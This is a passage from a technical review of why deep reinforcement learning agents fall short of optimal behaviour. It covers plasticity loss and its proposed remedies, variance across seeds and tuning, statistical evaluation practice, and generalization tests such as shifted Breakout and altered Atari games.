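Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the narrowing is largely avoidable. They generated each answer with the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. On 120 AIME problems, this raised the success rate per attempt from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from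 a few decisions and did not require losing variety elsewhere. Because the method runs both models at every step, it is a diagnostic tool.

Exaggerating the base model's own preferences without training helped on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. This is some evidence against the idea that training only sharpens preferences the base model already had.

The strongest evidence of new abilities comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces a programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each test problem in one family and solved none of them. Training with a pass/fail reward failed because there were no successes to reinforce. Partial credit for each test that a program passed led to some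 progress, but this stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

Sun and colleagues then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. If they had stopped after 400 steps, they might have concluded that the model had reached its limit.

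The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' measurements, because the usual pass/fail reward failed here. Partial credit requires a way to score attempts between failure and success. Programming tests provide this easily, but for a mathematical proof someone would have to grade the intermediate steps. In a separate set of problems about simulating bouncing balls, trained models coped with harder versions and with combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

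Whether such a jump is a new ability or an improvement in an old one may be partly a matter of definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length. If a solution takes 60 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 650,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 22. Measured by pass@128, the problem goes from almost never solved to almost always solved, although the model could already perform each step most of the time.

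## Networks that lose the ability to learn

During training, Berseth's agents played episodes that their final policies could not repeat. One possible reason is that their networks lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning. Where this happens, longer training will not reliably shrink the suboptimality gap, contrary to what the optimality view expects.

### A moving target

A network that learns to recognize cats trains on a fixed set of photographs with fixed labels. In reinforcement learning, the data and the training targets can both change, even if the environment never does (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026, *AltNet*). The agent collects its own data, so the data change whenever its policy does. Many algorithms also train on targets that include the network's own predictions, which is called bootstrapping, so the targets change as the network learns.

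Suppose a DQN agent in the ten-step corridor has learned, without discounting, that stopping earns 1. The target for moving right at the first step is then also 1, because the agent expects to earn at most 1 from the second step. When it first finds the reward of 10, only the target for the tenth step changes. Each time DQN refreshes its frozen copy of the network, the new value moves back one step, so the target for the first move reaches 10 only after nine refreshes.

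Each of these revisions starts from the weights left by the previous one. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, note that the theory of why large networks can fit their training data relies on random starting weights. In reinforcement learning, only the first problem starts from such weights.

### How to measure it

Maheshwari and colleagues say that a network has lost plasticity if training can no longer improve its performance as effectively as that of a fresh network. One direct test is to give the network something new to learn. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, add a random offset between −1 and 1 to each of the network's current predictions and train it for a fixed number of steps to match the result. Then

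plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before.

A value of 1 means that the network learned the offsets perfectly, and 0 means that it learned nothing.

This test doesn't show how much reward the agent loses. To estimate that, researchers usually apply a remedy for plasticity loss and measure how much the return improves. If the remedy works only by restoring plasticity, the improvement is a lower bound on the part of the gap that plasticity loss caused, since the remedy may not restore all of it. But most remedies also change other things, so this bound may not hold.

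### Features that collapse

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the last layer before the output. This layer turns each state and action into a list of numbers called features, and the network's value estimate is a weighted sum of them. If different states have nearly the same features, the network can't give them very different values.

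They measured this with the effective rank, the number of independent directions in which the features vary appreciably. If s₁, s₂, … are the sizes of the variation in each direction (the singular values), from largest to smallest, the effective rank is the smallest k for which

(s₁ + … + sₖ) / (s₁ + … + s_d) ≥ 0.99,

where d is the number of features. With sizes 97, 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the effective rank is 2. In Atari agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded play, it often fell to between 20 and 100, out of 512 features. The network behaved like a much smaller one, and scores generally fell along with the rank. More updates per step of play made both problems worse.

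Kumar and colleagues traced the collapse to bootstrapping. In a gridworld where a solver could compute Q⋆, the rank stayed high when they trained the network directly on Q⋆. It also stayed high when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the returns that followed each state. With bootstrapping, the rank collapsed even when they gave the network new random weights before each round of training. As the rank fell, the features became less able to represent Q⋆.

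Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty to the training loss that keeps the amounts of variation more even. DQN agents that learned from fixed data improved in all 16 Atari games tested, but those that collected their own data got worse. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the underlying cause.

### Too much practice on early data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attributed the loss of learning ability to overfitting to the agent's first experiences. They tested mainly on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). Like DQN, SAC learns action values from stored experience, but it also trains a separate policy and can handle continuous actions.

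An agent that stores all its experience and samples it uniformly trains on old data far more often than on new data. After a million steps, it will have trained on the experience from step 1,000 about 66 times as often as on the experience from step 900,000. Both counts are proportional to the replay ratio, the number of updates per step.

In an extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 data points, and SAC made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps. In a second test, an agent that made nine updates per step learned poorly. Nikishin and colleagues gave its stored experience to a new agent with the same settings, which improved rapidly and approached optimal performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from it.

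Their remedy is to replace some or all of an agent's network weights with new random ones at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. They reset all of SAC's networks every 200,000 steps. They reset only the last of five layers in SPR, an Atari agent built on Rainbow, and the last three of seven in DrQ, which learns control from images. The table compares these resets with the rank penalty.

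| Remedy | Agent and test | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| Rank penalty | DQN, fixed Atari data | +74.5% |
| Rank penalty | CQL (designed for fixed data), fixed Atari data | +14.1% |
| Rank penalty | Rainbow, collecting its own Atari data | +20.6% |
| Rank penalty | DQN, collecting its own Atari data | −11.5% |
| Resets | SPR, 26 Atari games, 100,000 steps each | 0.380 to 0.478 (+26%) |
| Resets | SAC, simulated robots | 501 to 656 (+31%) |
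| Resets | DrQ, simulated robots from images | 569 to 762 (+34%) |

The changes for the rank penalty are medians. The scores for resets are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, and the SPR scores are fractions of the human reference score.

The robot tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where an episode has 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 each, so no policy can score more than 1,000. Without resets, SAC scored 499 points below this maximum. Resets recovered 155 of those points, or 31%, and for DrQ they recovered 45% of the gap. The optimal score may be lower than 1,000, and if so, resets closed a larger share of the true gap. These shares are large, especially because Nikishin and colleagues had already chosen the best replay ratio for each agent with and without resets.

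However, resets may have helped in more than one way. In one task, a cart must swing up a pole and balance it, and the agent gets no reward until it succeeds. DrQ reached rewarded states in about 2% of its episodes but scored almost nothing until resets were added, when it learned a nearly optimal policy. In another task, DrQ's value estimates had grown far too large, and resets let it try again to learn stable ones. DrQ without resets failed to learn from its data in both tasks, but neither result shows that old weights had become harder to train in general.

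Each reset also makes the agent temporarily worse, which adds to its regret even if the final gap shrinks. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid most of this temporary drop by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experience, and they swap roles whenever the acting network is due for a reset. Averaged over four control tasks with four updates per step, the normalized area under the learning curve was 409 for SAC, 565 with ordinary resets and 617 with two networks. With one update per step, the figures were 430, 467 and 543. Ordinary resets helped less with one update per step, which fits the finding of Nikishin and colleagues that resets help more at higher replay ratios.

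### Neurons that fall silent

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a way to find neurons that no longer contribute to a network. The researchers divide each neuron's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and count the neuron as dormant if this ratio is at or below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0, only neurons whose output is always zero count. In Atari agents trained on a small amount of play, the number of dormant neurons rose during training as performance dropped.

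Their remedy, ReDo, gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output barely changes at first. In continuous control tasks, removing the dormant neurons didn't lower performance and ReDo didn't raise it, so a network can have many dormant neurons without losing measurable return. The researchers suggest that the networks were larger than these tasks needed. Full resets lowered performance in most of the same tasks.

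The measure also works less well in newer networks. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that a neuron's output can be a misleading sign of its ability to learn in networks with normalization, parallel branches or activation functions that never output exactly zero. In a network trained to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed neurons that could hardly learn any more and reset others that were still learning well. Liu and colleagues use the same ratio but replace the neuron's output with the size of its gradient, which training uses to update the neuron. Performance got worse as the share of neurons with tiny gradients grew. This supports the idea that the ability to learn matters more than current activity, although a small gradient can also mean that a neuron has nothing left to correct.

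### The ant on changing ground

Early studies of the problem examined agents on a single unchanging task. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tested whether networks also lose the ability to learn without reinforcement learning. Its networks learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence, and the loss of learning ability could be severe. The researchers proposed continual backpropagation, which keeps reinitializing a small share of little-used units during ordinary training.

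Dohare and colleagues, who published related results in *Nature* in 2024, popularized a reinforcement learning test called Slippery Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk while the friction of the ground changes at random every two million steps. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ordinary PPO collapses after about four million steps. A change to the optimizer delays the collapse, and a penalty on large weights (L2 regularization) prevents it, with or without continual backpropagation. The successful methods reach a reward of about 4,000.

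Grieco and colleagues attribute these results to exploration. For continuous actions, PPO draws each action from a bell curve around the network's preferred action μ, and training tends to narrow the width σ of that curve. With a single action a,

gradient with respect to μ = (a − μ)/σ², which is typically about 1/σ in size,

and the curvature, the rate at which this gradient changes with μ, has size 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradient becomes about ten times as large and the curvature a hundred times. A training step that used to be safe can then overshoot badly. Grieco and colleagues prove versions of these relations for PPO under some assumptions. They also confirmed them roughly in a simulated robot arm by repeatedly resetting σ.

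In Slippery Ant, they recorded how σ changed under the successful weight penalty, then imposed the same schedule on ordinary PPO without the penalty, which earned a comparable reward. When they tested the final policies without random actions, these two methods performed equivalently, while continual backpropagation with the weight penalty scored about 20% lower. The original comparison, which had favoured continual backpropagation, included the policies' random actions.

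The experiment shows that the width of exploration, σ, is enough to explain the benefit of the weight penalty in this benchmark. The result is less informative about DQN, which has no σ. In a second task, a robot arm had to adapt after the researchers locked one of its joints, and widening σ a single time helped far more than ordinary entropy bonuses. An agent that can't adapt may therefore have a network that can still learn but an exploration policy too narrow to supply new experience.

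### Five explanations

Wu and colleagues propose almost the opposite mechanism for agents that learn from stored experience. If a network has fitted the data from the first k − 1 episodes perfectly, those data give no gradient, and the new episode makes up only 1/k of the memory, which is 10% at the tenth episode and 0.1% at the thousandth. The gradient therefore shrinks as episodes accumulate, even if the new data are important.

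The simple 1/k result applies to the last step of an episode. Earlier steps also receive a gradient from changes in the bootstrapped targets. As a remedy, Wu and colleagues sample recent experience more often, and they report improvements with several algorithms.

Other researchers think runaway value estimates explain many cases. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this can happen. Training on a rewarded action also raises the estimate for the same action in the similar next state. DQN's target uses the highest estimate there, so a higher estimate can raise the target, which then raises the estimate again. If this continues, the estimate from a single reward r can grow to r/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99.

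Bordne and Biedenkapp tested plasticity loss against this explanation by training SAC on three control tasks with random noise in its observations or actions. On the four-legged robot, most failed runs had lost nearly all their plasticity, and noise made such a loss more likely. But under strong observation noise, the value estimates of ordinary SAC also exploded on this task. On a humanoid robot, value estimates did not explode comparably, and agents often failed after only a mild loss of plasticity. On the easiest task, noise increased average plasticity, and agents with more plasticity scored slightly worse.

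The advantage of periodic resets grew with observation noise, but the scores are relative to the best agent at each noise level, so they don't measure how far the agents were from optimal. The ranking of causes is tentative because it rests on only three tasks and five seeds per setting.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Evidence that it is not the whole cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rank collapse | Different states have nearly the same features. | The rank penalty made DQN worse when it collected its own data. |
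| Dormant neurons | Parts of the network stop responding. | Reviving them brought no gain in continuous control. |
| Loss curvature | Ordinary training steps overshoot. | In Slippery Ant, smaller steps prevented PPO's collapse but left its reward at about half that of the best methods. |
| Shrinking gradients | New data barely change the network. | Gradients grow as PPO's exploration narrows. |
| Value divergence | Estimates grow far beyond any possible return. | On the humanoid robot, agents failed without it. |

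Maheshwari and colleagues consider the cause of plasticity loss unknown. They cite Lyle and colleagues, who found that the link between each proposed sign and plasticity loss disappears or reverses in some cases. Several mechanisms may produce the same symptom, in which case a remedy that works for one algorithm may fail for another.

### Separating the causes

Nikishin and colleagues' transfer of stored experience is a good starting point for a decisive test. Researchers could take an agent that has stopped improving in an environment with a computed optimum, such as one from BRIDGE, and copy its network several times. One copy would get entirely new weights, one would be left unrepaired, and each of the others would get a single repair, such as a higher feature rank, revived neurons, smaller training steps, more weight on recent data or rescaled value estimates. All the copies would then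 train on the same stored experience for the same number of updates.

The difference in return between the fresh and unrepaired copies would show how much return the agent loses by keeping its old weights, as a share of the known gap. If one repair recovered as much return as new weights did, the problem it fixes would be enough to explain that loss in that environment. Researchers should also damage healthy networks in each of these ways to check that the damage causes the failure rather than just accompanying it. They would need to repeat the comparison with agents that keep collecting data, because learning from fixed data can itself cause rank collapse.

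PPO does not keep a replay buffer, so testing whether its network can still learn would require a new batch of experience, collected by a policy with a wide σ. The old network and a fresh one would both train on this batch. If the old network learned just as well, it would not have lost its ability to learn, and the failure would count as premature loss of exploration.

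## How much does the gap depend on the random seed and the tuning?

Many of the gaps described so far come from a few training runs with one or two choices of settings. For example, Berseth used four seeds per experiment, and BRIDGE judged each algorithm by the median of five. Different seeds or a different network size might have produced a different gap, and several studies have measured how much the gap varies.

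### The same program, run ten times

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, using the same program and settings and changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, gave p = 0.0016. If a paper had presented the two groups as an old method and a new one, most readers would have wrongly concluded that the new method was better.

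Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so this one split shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often.

Seeds also matter on easy tasks. Irpan ran one algorithm ten times on Pendulum, where the agent tries to balance a pendulum upright and earns more reward the closer it gets. Three of the ten runs failed. He would suspect a bug if a supervised learning program failed that often, but in deep RL he counts it as working. He thinks a policy that finds good examples early goes on to collect better ones, while a less lucky policy grows more confident that any change will fail. *Let's Play Again* (2019) similarly warns that unlucky initial weights or early random actions can leave an agent in a local optimum.

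### Four failures and one success

Suppose that five agents train on the ten-step corridor. Four learn to stop at once and one learns to walk to the end, so their returns are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 10. The mean is 2.8, which gives a suboptimality gap of 7.2, but four of the agents have a gap of 9 and the fifth is optimal. The mean would be the same if every agent learned a policy that reached the end one time in five and otherwise stopped at once, although none of them would be optimal.

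The usual 95% confidence interval for the mean of these five returns runs from −2.2 to 7.8, even though no policy in the corridor can earn less than 1. The calculation assumes that returns are spread symmetrically around the mean, and these are not.

The measured gap also changes from one experiment to the next. If each seed has a 20% chance of success, an experiment with five runs has these possible results:

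| Successful runs | Probability | Mean return | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 41% | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 3 or more | 6% | 6.4 or more | 3.6 or less |

If an algorithm solves the corridor on 20% of seeds, a third of five-seed experiments would show no successes. Two laboratories that each ran five seeds would get different means 68% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success requires 14 runs. Researchers would need about 80 runs of each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that another algorithm succeeds on 40% of seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recommends this kind of calculation, called power analysis, for planning deep RL experiments.

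Researchers rarely train that many agents. Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven well-known papers, and found that none averaged more than nine runs and two reported only their best few. In the corridor, reporting only the best of the five runs would give a gap of zero.

Confidence intervals can mislead if they are too narrow. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) computed several kinds of interval from ten DQN runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. Four of them did not contain the mean estimated from 250 runs. An interval based on very weak assumptions did, but such intervals stay extremely wide even with many runs.

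### What changed when researchers re-analysed Atari results

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps per game. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their 100 runs to see what other researchers might have reported with different seeds.

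The usual summary, the median human-normalized score over the games, was very unstable. Even with 100 runs in each set, the medians of two sets of runs of the same algorithm could differ by 20%. The median was also biased: for the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs was 0.03 higher than from 100 runs, while SPR's average advantage over a rival was only 0.08.

Some published rankings no longer held. Earlier papers had placed OTR ahead of DER, another adaptation of Rainbow to small amounts of data, but the larger sample suggests that DER may be better. CURL had seemed to beat DER because its researchers reported the maximum over several evaluations instead of the score at the end of training. Scored the same way, DER did far better than CURL's published result. On Atari games with 200 million frames, the intervals of several algorithms overlapped, although one had been reported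 to beat another. On Procgen, UCB-DrAC had been reported to improve on PLR, but it had only a 40–50% chance of beating PLR in a randomly chosen game.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, taken over the pooled runs from all games. It needs far fewer runs than the median does to detect an improvement. To get a 95% confidence interval, a program draws at random from each game's runs, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results.

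The interquartile mean is good for comparing algorithms, but it can hide what matters for the distance from the optimum. In the corridor, dropping the highest and lowest of the five returns leaves three returns of 1, so the one optimal agent disappears. An algorithm that failed on one seed in five would look perfect. Agarwal and colleagues also propose performance profiles, which avoid this problem:

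F(τ) = share of all runs with a normalized score above τ

If scores were normalised so that random play is 0 and the computed optimum is 1, the performance profile just below τ = 1 would give the share of runs that are essentially optimal.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* defines an "optimality gap" as the average amount by which runs fall short of the human reference score, ignoring any excess. With the human score set to 1, a run at 0.6 counts as 0.4 and a run at 5 counts as 0, so the gap can be zero even when play isn't optimal.

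### Evaluation rules

The optimum can depend on the rules of the test. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the original Atari console had no source of randomness and that the standard emulator was fully deterministic. An agent could therefore score well by memorizing one good sequence of button presses. To prevent this, they recommend sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action and which Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues later added to BRIDGE.

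Machado and colleagues describe other differences between papers that affect scores:

- Some researchers end a training episode when the agent loses a life, and others only when the game is over. The first rule can teach an agent to avoid dying, but it can also lower its score. Machado and colleagues recommend the second.
- Some give each agent the same number of episodes. Good players have longer episodes, so they get more experience, which can exaggerate their lead. A fixed number of frames avoids this.
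- Some choose an algorithm's settings using all the games on which they later test it, and others choose settings separately for each game. Machado and colleagues prefer to choose them on a few training games and then test on the rest.

### Settings that decide whether an agent learns

Hyperparameters are the settings of an algorithm that researchers choose before training starts, such as the size of each update, the size of the network and the weight of the entropy bonus.

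Henderson and colleagues varied the size of the policy network while keeping everything else fixed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO's average return was 2,790 with two layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300. On HalfCheetah, the larger network lowered PPO's return from 2,201 to −1,180. The same change improved the return of DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous actions, from 4,198 to 5,579 on HalfCheetah, so the larger network isn't worse in general. With the larger network, each PPO update changed the policy about 33 times as much by a standard measure, so a smaller step size might have restored PPO's performance.

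Reward scaling, which multiplies every reward by a constant, also made a large difference. On HalfCheetah, DDPG failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. Scaling by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, but it does change the size of the targets and gradients the networks learn from, which caused the failure.

Even the choice of implementation affects the results. Henderson and colleagues ran different implementations of the same two algorithms with matching settings for 2 million steps. The table gives the average return over five runs.

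| Algorithm | Program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllab++ | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

Of the three TRPO implementations, the Baselines version was the best on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. The implementations differ in details that papers often leave out, such as how they train the value estimates, so "TRPO" in two papers may refer to noticeably different algorithms.

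In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied up to 11 hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC on small control tasks, gridworlds and simulated robots, with five seeds each. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases.

Returns usually fell gradually as a hyperparameter moved away from its best value, and one or two hyperparameters accounted for most of the effect in each environment. Which ones mattered differed between environments: for PPO, it was the learning rate on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, while on Pendulum it was the limit on how far one update can change the policy. Settings that work in one environment are therefore a poor guide to what will work in another.

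Automatic search works well because performance changes so smoothly with the settings. On three Procgen games, the search program DEHB, which tries many settings in short runs and continues only the promising ones, found settings that ranked slightly ahead of the published ones for the algorithm IDAAC. DEHB used 64 training runs, compared with 810 for the published settings.

The search can also overfit to its seeds. In Acrobot, an episode costs one point per step until the arm is up, for at most 500 steps, so lower scores are better. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on some seeds and tested the winning settings on others:

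| Search method | Tuning seeds | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |

The settings that DEHB found with five seeds did very well during tuning, but on new seeds they scored 465, close to the 500 of an agent that never gets the arm up. Random search held up better on new seeds, although its best tuning scores were worse. More tuning seeds helped in some cases, but beyond three the results generally got worse, probably because each candidate then takes more compute to test and the search becomes harder.

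### More data can reverse a ranking

Researchers usually tune and test algorithms at one fixed amount of training, and the best algorithm at that amount may not be the best at another. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compares algorithms on Atari at 100,000 steps and at 200 million frames, which is about 500 times as much experience. Algorithms that learn the whole distribution of returns, such as C51, lead at 200 million frames. At 100,000 steps, C51 had a median human-normalized score of 0.09, while the dueling network, a simpler design from 2016, had 0.23. The dueling network also led on the 20th percentile of scores (0.08 against 0.03), but C51 had a slightly higher mean (0.31 against 0.29).

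Korkmaz's main complaint is that researchers used the algorithms that did best at 200 million frames as the baselines at 100,000 steps, which made new methods look better than they were. One paper reported that its algorithm, DrQ, beat DER by 82%. DrQ builds on the dueling network, and its advantage over that network alone was 11%. In the later rerun by Agarwal and colleagues, DrQ did worse than the dueling network. Because rankings can change with the amount of data, it is also unsafe to infer from a small experiment which algorithm will come closest to the optimum with more data.

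A theorem for simplified agents, whose value estimates are weighted sums of d features, explains how this can happen. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over K episodes grows like

d√K + √d × I × K,

where I measures how badly the features can represent the values. A model with more features has more to learn, which makes the first term larger, but it can fit the values better, which makes I smaller. Here is an invented example:

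| Episodes | Small model (d = 25, I = 0.1) | Large model (d = 100, I = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 11,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 525,000 | 200,000 |

The small model is ahead until about 35,000 episodes, when the large one overtakes it. When both terms are divided by the number of episodes, the first shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.5 for the small model and 0.1 for the large one. In this setting, more training can't remove the part of the gap that comes from the model. Deep networks learn their own features, so the formula gives no numbers for them.

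### Poor tuning or real evidence?

These results support two opposite readings of the measured gaps. A supporter of the optimality view can argue that careless experiments cause much of the shortfall. PPO's score of 61 on Hopper would have looked like a failure of the algorithm, but a smaller network raised it to 2,790. If automatic search can match months of hand-tuning with a tenth of the runs, many published gaps may be larger than they need to be. BRIDGE tried only two values of one training parameter, so better tuning might turn some of PPO's failures into successes.

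The opposing argument is that the sensitivity itself counts against treating trained agents as optimal. A trained agent depends on the seed, the program and the reward scale, none of which affect the optimal policy, so predicting what a particular agent will do requires information that the theory of optimal policies leaves out. Tuning also works only when agents' scores differ. It could choose between PPO networks on Hopper because some of them earned far more than others, but in Pitfall, where ordinary agents never find a treasure, it would at best select the agents that stand still. A well-tuned result may itself be lucky, since the winning settings in Acrobot often failed on new seeds.

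Whether the best or the typical result is more useful depends partly on how people choose the agents they use. If they can train many agents and keep the best, an algorithm that reaches optimal behaviour on 20% of seeds has about a 95% chance of producing at least one optimal agent in 14 runs. If training takes so much compute that they can do it only once, the typical result matters more, and the best possible settings matter only if someone can find them with little compute. Large training runs are especially difficult to tune because they are the hardest to repeat.

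Researchers could measure how much each side explains in an environment with a computed optimum. The gap of the average agent with default settings splits into three parts:

gap = (optimum − best run) + (best run − tuned mean) + (tuned mean − default mean)

Suppose the optimal score is 100, an agent averages 30 with default settings and 70 with tuned settings, and its best tuned run scores 95. Of the 70-point gap at default settings, poor tuning accounts for 40 points and bad luck with the seed for 25, and the best agent still falls 5 points short. Researchers should replay the best agent on new episodes before using its score, because a lucky evaluation would make the remaining gap look too small.

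For this calculation, papers would have to report more than they usually do: the score of every run, the settings they tried, and the number of tuning runs. They would also have to use separate seeds for tuning and testing, as Eimer and colleagues recommend. They should also give the share of fresh runs that reach the optimum, at several tuning budgets and several amounts of training. If that share approached 100% as the tuning budget grew, poor tuning would be a good explanation for the gap. If it levelled off at, say, 60%, the remaining failures would be due to the algorithm, and a model of its agents would have to include them. Running the same test with settings chosen on other environments would show whether agents can reach the optimum without being tuned for the task.

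## What happens when the environment changes slightly?

Researchers usually test an agent in the environment where it trained. An agent that performs close to optimally there may still depend on details that could easily change, such as the order of the levels or the colour of the ball. To test for this, researchers freeze the trained network, change one thing in the environment and compare the scores before and after.

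### Two optimal agents in the corridor

Suppose each step of the ten-step corridor has a blue door that leads on and a grey door that doesn't. At each step, the doors are on the same sides in every episode. One agent has memorized the sides (left, left, right and so on), while another always takes the blue door. Both earn 10, so both have a gap of zero.

Now someone shuffles the doors so that the blue one is equally likely to be on either side. The agent that follows the colour still earns 10, but the agent that memorized the sides does no better than the coin-flipper. If someone instead leaves the doors in place and swaps their colours, the agent that memorized the sides still earns 10 and the agent that follows the colour earns 1.

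Training in the original corridor has no reason to favour either agent, because they make the same moves and receive the same rewards.

### Memorized levels

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. In one experiment, the researchers instead trained PPO agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every episode started on the same level, finishing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the episode, much as in an Atari game. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. The same agents then did so badly on randomly chosen levels that the researchers concluded the agents had learned almost nothing general.

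The agents see the screen, so they may have memorized what to press on each familiar screen rather than a fixed sequence of button presses, but the effect would be the same. PPO may also have memorized its responses in the 32 Procgen environments that it solved in BRIDGE. Each is one fixed level, so solving it doesn't show that PPO had learned to play the game.

Agents trained with sticky actions may still memorize screens. In a study of gridworld mazes, Zhang, Vinyals, Munos and Bengio found that neither sticky actions nor random starts reliably prevented overfitting to the training levels, as reported in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018).

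### Breakout with a shifted paddle

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained A3C, a policy-gradient method, on their own version of Breakout. They then changed the layout but not the way the ball moves or the events that earn points. For comparison, they tested their own program, the Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules (such as what happens when the ball hits a brick) and uses them to plan. The table gives the average scores without further training.

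| Change | A3C, screen only | A3C, screen and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Bricks that reappear elsewhere when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on the standard layout, so the shifted paddle and the wall hardly affected it. There is no A3C score on the standard layout, so it is unclear how far its performance fell. A3C trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the usual Atari budget, so some of its low scores may reflect poor learning. The averages also come from the best two of five runs and vary widely. For example, A3C's average of 0.6 with the shifted paddle has a standard deviation of 20.

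Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem, because both programs had finished learning. Six colours of brick earned a point and two colours lost one. The bad bricks were scattered at random in training, but in the test all the good bricks were on one half of the screen and the bad ones on the other. An agent that had learned which colours earn points should aim at the good half. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.8 from the screen alone and 1.6 with object data, while the Schema Network averaged 5.8.

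### Easier games, lower scores

A drop in score is hard to interpret if the changed game is more difficult. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for changes that make Atari games easier, or at least no harder. Their tool changes a game by overwriting values in the emulator's memory. An early version, described in *HackAtari* (2024), offered 50 variations on 16 games, and the newer one has more than 224 on 33 games.

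The researchers tested six deep RL agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. They also recruited ordinary people, who practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. The study used 15 games and kept the results of 128 people. The table gives scores before and after the change for three of the agents, including IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once.

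| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
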